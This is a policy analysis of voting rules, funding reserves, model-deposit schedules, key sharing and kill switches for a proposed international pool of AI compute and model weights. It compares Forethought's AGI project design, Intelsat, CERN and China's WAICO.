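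When the United States withheld its funding over Palestine's admission, UNESCO had to cut its work in countries that had nothing to do with the dispute, but Palestine remained a member. The United States lost its vote in the General Conference in 2013 and left at the end of 2018. It returned in 2023, then announced that it would leave again at the end of 2026. An AI pool might find a similar loss of funding harder to absorb, because a large budget cut could keep it from buying the next generation of chips.

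Prepaid funds would give the other members time if the dominant state stopped paying. If that state pays 40% of the costs, a reserve equal to one year's budget can replace its payments for two and a half years. The pool should keep this reserve in several countries, because a government can freeze money held in its own banks. The pool should also take ownership of contributed chips when they arrive. Pledges to provide money or machines later would give the dominant state another chance to refuse, much as credit lines to the IMF do for the members that provide them.

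A charter can suspend the votes and supply of a member that is behind on its dues, but it cannot make that member's legislature pay. Under the US Constitution, the Treasury can spend money only if Congress has appropriated it, and a treaty does not count as an appropriation. The other members could win an arbitration over unpaid dues and still have no way to collect them.

### Newer models and repairs

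A state that has deposited one model can let it become outdated by withholding the next. This requires no action from the state, as with blocked appointments at the WTO.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes the Financial Times' report that comparable American organisations got access. When ENISA began testing Mythos 5 that month, it still lacked the newer version. Anthropic has not explained the decision, and nothing public suggests that the US government ordered it. OpenAI had let the British institute test GPT-6 Astra shortly before, so this may have been a single case. It still shows that a user who has an agreement with a developer can fall behind without anyone formally refusing them access.

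A deposit schedule would make this kind of delay a breach. The deadline should be short. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came out twelve weeks apart, and at that pace a pool that received each model six months after its release could be two versions behind. The schedule should start when the developer first gives the model to any outside customer. Otherwise, a developer could delay the deposit indefinitely by serving a few favoured users and putting off general release. The schedule should also cover the software needed to run the model, because the weights are of little use without it.

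The treaty would bind states, but private companies own most of the leading models, so each supplier state would need a law requiring its developers to hand over the weights, and probably money to compensate them. The pool could check for weakened copies by running the same tests on the deposited model and the public one. A model that the developer used only internally would be harder to detect.

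Machines need similar arrangements because chips fail and their software needs security updates that may come only from the manufacturer. A charter can require a stock of spare parts, the right to use other repairers and a deposited copy of the manufacturer's code. Two years' worth of spares gives the pool two years to find another supplier. If there is only one manufacturer and its government refuses a licence, the pool will keep running on ageing machines until too few still work.

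### Pressure on members to leave

A powerful state may also try to persuade other governments not to take part. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to 35 countries that had signed an American-backed statement on AI in June. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc 2026) describes the draft's warning that these countries could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. The American initiative, Pax Silica, coordinates supply chains for AI models, chips and critical minerals and offers its members shared investment opportunities. The Chinese one is the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

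Kazakhstan was then the only country in both groups. The draft concerned membership of a rival's initiative, which is more provocative than joining a neutral pool, and it may change before anyone sends it. But a dominant state could use the same method against a pool it disliked. It could privately warn each member that it would lose access to American chips or models if it stayed, and the members might leave one by one without anyone proposing to close the pool.

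States that lose access may still work with the country that cut them off. *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in late June while they were still shut out of the restricted models. They may have wanted influence over future restrictions. An official from the United Arab Emirates told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls instead of having them imposed. Governments that think this way might give up a smaller pool if that improved their standing in Washington.

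A charter can slow departures by requiring a year's notice and keeping the leaving state's chips until the notice period ends. It can also forbid members from punishing one another for belonging to the pool, but this ban would be hard to enforce because a government can raise a tariff or delay an arms sale without giving the real reason. The charter does not bind states outside the pool.

Departures also raise the dominant state's share of the votes, so any cap on that share should adjust automatically when a member leaves.

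### When a government overrides its own promise

Most of these protections depend on a government keeping a commitment it has the power to break. In the United States, treaties and acts of Congress have equal rank. The Supreme Court held in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888) that when the two conflict, American courts must apply the later one, provided the treaty has force in domestic law. If the United States ratified a pool's charter in 2027 and Congress banned the export of model weights in 2029, American courts would apply the ban. The United States would still be in breach of the treaty, but the other members would have to pursue that claim elsewhere.

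ANCHOR

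## Decision rules for shared AI compute and model weights

A well-drafted voting rule can leave a government no lawful way to refuse supply on its own, though no voting rule can stop a government from breaking its promises. Forethought's January 2026 design for an international AGI project is the most detailed published proposal to check for such a rule, because it covers votes, encryption keys and off-switches. Forethought describes the design as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

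### How large the American vote could become

The project would have nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would own 52% of it and the other eight would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals who buy shares could not vote.

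That exception could increase the American share of the votes considerably.

| Whose equity carries votes | Voting equity | US share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, if countries buy the whole 23% | 100 | 52% |
| The same, but without the 10% reserve | 90 | 57.8% |
| The founders' and the reserve | 77 | 67.5% |
| The founders' only | 67 | 77.6% |

The US would have 67.5% before the project sold anything, and also if companies bought everything on sale. It is unclear whether the reserve carries votes. Forethought bases votes on equity but gives board seats only to countries with more than 1% of the investment. Even India, with about 18% of the world's people, would receive only about 0.9% from the reserve.

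The US share of 67.5% is just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions. In Forethought's main text, these decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the US would need five other founders to agree. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition, which would let the US release weights, exclude an applicant or amend the treaty on its own.

Washington would lose this power once other countries had bought more than one of the 23 percentage points of equity on sale. But the timing of sales is not on the list of major decisions, so Washington could delay them by simple majority. Drafters could prevent this by writing the founders' condition into the treaty and calculating the two-thirds threshold from all equity, including unsold shares and shares owned by companies.

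### What each country could block

Forethought's list of major decisions includes deploying a model, releasing its weights and ruling on whether a country is in good standing. Allocating machine time is not on the list, so it would presumably need only a simple majority. The table assumes the US has 52% of the votes.

| Step | What it needs | Can the US refuse alone? | Who else can refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
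| Allocating machine time | simple majority | yes | nobody, if the US is in favour |
| Deploying a model or releasing weights | two-thirds of votes and of founders | yes | any four founders |
| Decrypting the weights | six of nine founders | no | any four founders |
| Keeping the data centres running | no founder using a kill switch | unclear | perhaps any one founder |

Countries outside the founding group could block almost nothing. Even if they held the whole reserve and bought every share on sale, they would have 33% of the votes, slightly less than they need to block a major decision.

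Forethought lists deploying a model as a major decision but does not mention withdrawing one. If withdrawal counts as an ordinary decision, the US would need allies' support to give a member access but could take that access away alone. The charter should therefore classify both deployment and withdrawal.

Admission to the project has the opposite default. A country that is willing to invest and follow the rules joins unless two-thirds vote to exclude it, because exclusion is a major decision. With 52% of the votes, the US could veto an exclusion but could not impose one on its own. So Forethought already uses a reversed vote for membership, although members would still need an ordinary vote to get a model.

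### Keys and kill switches

Forethought does not specify how the founders would share control of the encrypted weights, but cryptographers have had a suitable method since the 1970s. The custodian encodes the decryption key as a point on the curve of a degree-five polynomial and gives each founder a different point on that curve. Any six founders can combine their points to recover the key, but five can learn nothing about it from theirs.

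The US can therefore veto a decision put to a vote, but it cannot stop the other founders from using their keys. Six of them could breach the treaty and run a model that Washington had refused to release, using the half of the project's machines outside the US. Forethought wants the keys to guard against an American takeover, which they would do badly if Washington could block their use. The difficulty is that the voters and the key holders can reach different decisions on the same request.

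Encryption also protects a model less while it is in use. The weights have to be decrypted to run the model, so a government that seized a running data centre might be able to copy them unless the hardware prevented it. Forethought makes the scheme conditional on technical feasibility.

The kill switches are harder to assess, because Forethought does not specify whether the leader of one founding country could act alone, or whether a switch would shut down every site or only those in that country. If one leader could stop every site, each of the nine founders would have a veto over continued supply. If each independently had a 2% chance of using it in a given year, for any reason, the chance of at least one shutdown that year would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%.

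If each founder's switch worked only on machines in its own country, the US could stop half the machines, and the other founders could not shut that half down if the US seized it. If a shutdown instead required three leaders to act together, the US could not stop the machines alone, and the other founders could still shut down a data centre that the US had seized. Under the same 2% assumption, the yearly chance that three leaders would want a shutdown falls below 0.1%.

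### Why Forethought gives the US control

Forethought supports the American majority mainly because it is feasible. The US already dominates AI, and the most likely alternatives to an international project, whether private or public, would also leave it dominant. A majority holder can also decide quickly. Forethought relies on the two-thirds rules for the most important decisions because it doesn't want any single country to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

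Feasibility is a good reason to make large concessions to the US, but it does not explain why the US needs control over routine supply. A veto over the release of weights can prevent a disaster, whereas control over another member's computing time mainly provides leverage in unrelated disputes.

Forethought also intends the treaty to be temporary, with permanent arrangements to follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. Intelsat's members ended the American veto in a similar renegotiation, but the US still needed their ground stations and their business then. Five years after AGI, the other founders may have little left that the US needs, so they should settle the supply rule before they sign.

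### The same project with a 40% cap

Intelsat's 1971 agreement capped the largest member's votes at 40% and let a decision pass with the support of all but three governors. Suppose Forethought's board had 19 governors, nine from the founders and ten from other countries. If the American governor held 40% of the votes and the other 18 shared the rest equally, each of those 18 would have 3⅓%.

The US would then need four allies to pass an ordinary decision and three to block one. To pass a major decision by weight, it would need eight allies, including at least five founders. It could still defeat any proposal by weight on its own, but 16 governors could pass the proposal by number instead, so the US would need three allies to block a major decision.

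The route by number also removes the conflict between votes and keys. If at most three governors oppose a release, then at most three founders oppose it, and the other six or more founders are enough to decrypt the weights.

The cap has to apply to votes rather than equity. If the US owned 40% of the shares and companies owned 23% without voting rights, the US would have 40/77 of the votes, or 52%.

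Even so, three allies are not many. Seven of the other eight founders have defence treaties with the US, and some would find it hard to refuse an American request to vote no. The cap makes blocking harder, but as long as supply needs a vote, an applicant the US opposes still needs 16 governors to vote against the wishes of a state that protects many of their countries.

### Shareholders, CERN and treaties to halt development

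Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* quotes a list by the legal scholars Posner and Sykes of how voting rules differ. Besides weights and thresholds, the list includes "cameralism", under which separate groups of states must each approve a decision. In Forethought's design, the founders form one such group, and two-thirds of them must approve. Other models for an AI body use different rules.

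CERN gives each member state one vote and decides most questions by simple majority. Under the same rule, six members of a ten-member AI body could approve supply to any member, and no single state could block it. But CERN's largest contributor, Germany, pays only about a fifth of the budget, and the US is not a member. A state that supplied half of the AI body's chips would be unlikely to accept a tenth of the votes. The CERN rule is therefore much better suited to the partnership of mid-sized economies proposed by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey than to a pool with one dominant member.

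Another approach leaves AGI to private companies and lets governments anywhere buy their shares. A company and its home government can each veto any important step. Shareholders receive profits and help choose directors, but they have no right to service. A foreign government that owns a tenth of the company could lose access to the model and still collect dividends. This design needs no new treaty and little public money, and it may be a good way to spread AI's profits. It does very little to secure supply, because even a company that wants to serve its foreign owners must obey an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

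Treaties to halt or limit AI development carry the opposite risk, that a member will be able to permit too much. Forethought's design includes such a limit, under which members could not train a model using more than 10²⁷ calculations without the project's approval. Neither that approval nor a change to the limit is on the list of major decisions, so the US could use its 52% to permit an American training run and refuse a Japanese one.

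A treaty meant to halt AI development should require a very large majority for any exemption, so that a small minority can veto exemptions and preserve the ban the members agreed to. That veto should not extend to access to existing models. A state that has given up training its own models depends more on access to those of others, and would be very vulnerable if a single member could block that access.

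### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China has started its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, Xinhua reported. Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to the Russian news site Vesti (2026).

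A Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, but the official announcements do not give the Council's voting rule. The foreign ministry's summary omits it, and the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress (2026) ratified the agreement in a single sentence, published without the treaty's text.

China's power to block therefore depends on a rule that outsiders cannot assess from these documents. If each of the 38 members had one vote and a simple majority decided, China would need 18 allies to defeat a proposal that everyone voted on. Under consensus, China or any other member could block a proposal alone. If votes were proportional to contributions and China paid more than a third of the budget, it could veto any proposal that needed a two-thirds majority.

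WAICO currently appears to have little to withhold. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI, but mentions no shared chips or deposited weights. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) notes that Beijing presents its cheap open-source models as a public good.

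Open weights protect a member better than any voting rule for a model already released, because China cannot take back a copy the member has downloaded. But they give the member no right to the next model, which a Chinese developer could keep closed, by choice or on Beijing's orders. Nothing in the published summaries suggests that the Council could object. If WAICO later offers machine time from data centres in China, its members will face the same risks from their host as members of an American-hosted pool do.

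### A divided rule

Members of a pool could use a different rule for each kind of decision, so that sharing an hour of machine time doesn't require the same vote as handing over a permanent copy of a dangerous model. The table shows one version.

| Decision | Rule | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Machine time and API access | formula and release criteria | supply continues |
| Delivery of weights | release criteria, then a 14-day wait | the custodian delivers |
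| Suspending a member or stopping a delivery | 55% of the votes and half the members, leaving out the member concerned | supply continues |
| Temporary pause | any one member | supply resumes after 72 hours |
| Changing the charter | two-thirds of the votes | the charter stays as it is |

A member that pays 5% of the costs would get 5% of the machine time, as long as it met the criteria. Under this formula, members avoid unstable majority bargaining and the dominant state gives up little. The formula works badly in emergencies, because a member under cyberattack may suddenly need far more than its usual share. The pool could reserve a tenth of its capacity for such cases and let the staff allocate it under fixed criteria.

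Suspension works by reversed vote, so the accusers must assemble the majority. Suppose one of the smaller members is accused on the 19-member board with the American cap. The other 18 hold 96⅔% of the votes, and 55% of that is about 53% of all votes. The US would need eight allies to suspend the member, which makes nine of the 18. Without the US, suspension would take 16 of the remaining 17, so the US would need the support of at least two of them to protect the member.

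These thresholds are lower than the two-thirds that many bodies require for serious decisions. They have to be lower because a reversed vote already favours the accused member, and also requiring two-thirds or more could leave a dangerous member connected for months.

The dominant state can safely keep its veto over the charter, because a failed amendment doesn't interrupt anyone's supply. The US could block any amendment alone, since it would hold 40% of the votes and amendments could not pass by a count of members instead. But the charter would have to define the models it covers by a general rule, such as every model that a developer sells to outside customers. If it listed models by name, each new release would need an amendment, and the US could block the supply of new models.

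The temporary pause is for emergencies that cannot wait for a vote. Any member could stop supply to one other member for 72 hours by stating in writing which release criterion the recipient had broken. The pause would lapse unless the members confirmed it by the majority required for a suspension. Each member could pause supply to the same recipient only once in any 90 days, and nobody could use the same accusation twice. A single hostile member could therefore interrupt another member's supply for at most three days in any 90.

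A pause would affect only one recipient and end automatically, unlike Forethought's kill switches on their broadest reading. The pool would still need kill switches that several founders could use together, because a pause would not help against a government that had seized the machines.

### Four cases

Suppose American intelligence learns that a member is using pooled machines to prepare an attack on a power grid. The US calls a pause, and the machines stop serving that member within the hour. The US then has three days to persuade eight other governments to extend the pause. It may have proof but be unwilling to reveal how it got it. An independent panel could examine the evidence in private, but this would help only if the members trusted the panel. If too few governments are convinced, supply resumes and the attack may go ahead. This risk is the main drawback of the divided rule, since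 an American veto would have kept the machines off indefinitely.

If the accusation is a pretext and the US wants a concession in a trade dispute, the member loses up to three days of machine time. The US must name a broken criterion and find eight governments willing to endorse the claim, and it cannot repeat the pause once it lapses. The pool could also make the US repay the lost hours. A member with a thirtieth of the machine time would lose as much in three days as the US, with 40%, receives in about six hours, so repayment would compensate the member but hardly deter the US. The US would instead be deterred by the prospect of failing to prove its case in front of the other members.

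With three allies voting alongside it, the US would have half of all the votes. Under the capped rule from Intelsat, the four could block a supply decision for as long as they stayed together. Under the divided rule, the member would keep its supply until five more governments joined the four. The four could try calling pauses in turn, for a total of 12 days in 90, but each pause would need a new accusation.

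A larger bloc would be more dangerous, because the US and the other eight founders make nine members, exactly enough to suspend any country outside the founding group. Raising the threshold from half the members to two-thirds would require at least three non-founders to agree, but would also make it harder to act on a sincere warning within three days. The newer members would be right to insist on two-thirds when the founders are as closely allied as Forethought's.

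The hardest case is a member's refusal to deposit its next model, because the other members can't obtain the model by outvoting it. Forethought's design handles this better than a deposit scheme because the project itself trains and owns the models, and members promise not to train frontier models elsewhere. A founder therefore has no separate model to withhold unless it breaks that promise. But with 52% of the votes, the US could probably refuse to fund the next training run, whereas with a 40% cap it would need three allies to do so.

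Members that depend on deposits could pay their yearly contributions to a third party, which would pass on the money only when the new weights arrived. Any promise they made not to train their own models could also lapse if a deposit was late. Both steps would penalize refusal, but neither would give members the model, and building a replacement could take them years. The divided rule protects access to what the pool already has, but not to what the dominant state has yet to hand over.

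### Would the dominant state join?

The case against joining is strongest for model weights. A state that is outvoted can limit most of its losses by leaving, but not the loss from a copy already delivered. If partners paid 60% of the $20.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading chip cluster in 2028, the US would save about $12 billion. At an assumed cost to the US of $1 trillion per harmful delivery, the expected loss would exceed that saving if membership raised the chance of one such delivery by more than 1.2 percentage points.

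The same researchers estimate that the US also has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute. Its export laws already let it choose who gets American models. The divided rule would require the US to give up a power it used as recently as June 2026. Congress would have to agree, and legislators could fairly ask what the country would get in return that it could not buy.

Forethought argues that the US cannot buy everything its partners could offer. Partners could guarantee it priority access to advanced chips and commit their suppliers to selling only to the project. Their engineers might be willing to work on a shared technology but refuse to help build one that left their own countries powerless. Partners could also threaten to withhold the lithography machines that chip factories need, close their markets to American AI, or sell to China instead. Forethought concedes that many of these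 threats look unlikely today.

Forethought's study of Intelsat adds evidence that a dominant state may share without being forced to. The US could have built a satellite network alone. Comsat raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before the 1964 agreements, while European governments had concluded they could not build a rival system. The US committed to a shared network anyway, largely to win over developing countries in its contest with the Soviet Union.

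A similar motive may exist now. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, compares the US-China rivalry over AI to the Cold War, and WAICO is recruiting the same kinds of country that Washington courted in the 1960s. An American offer of guaranteed access would be a strong response. But the State Department's draft warning to its partners in August 2026 suggests that Washington may prefer to threaten exclusion.

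American interest in a joint AI project depends largely on what US leaders expect from AI. If they think it will matter about as much as electricity did, the main attraction is sharing the cost. Forethought argues that if they expect AI to improve itself very quickly, a joint project becomes more likely, because other countries will fear being left powerless and make threats they would not consider today. But the same belief could persuade Washington to keep every advantage, because a lead of a few months would be worth far more. Forethought's argument works only if the partners can do serious damage before that lead becomes decisive. The Netherlands and Japan probably could, through their control of chip-making equipment, but most other states could not.

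The US is therefore much more likely to accept the divided rule for machine time and API access than for copies of its best models. A pool could start with those services and add the weights of older models, since a mistaken delivery of these would do less harm. The other members could start without waiting for the US. Forethought recommends that a group of democracies form a coalition first and negotiate with the US together, and a coalition that already ran a small pool would have a working supply rule to propose.
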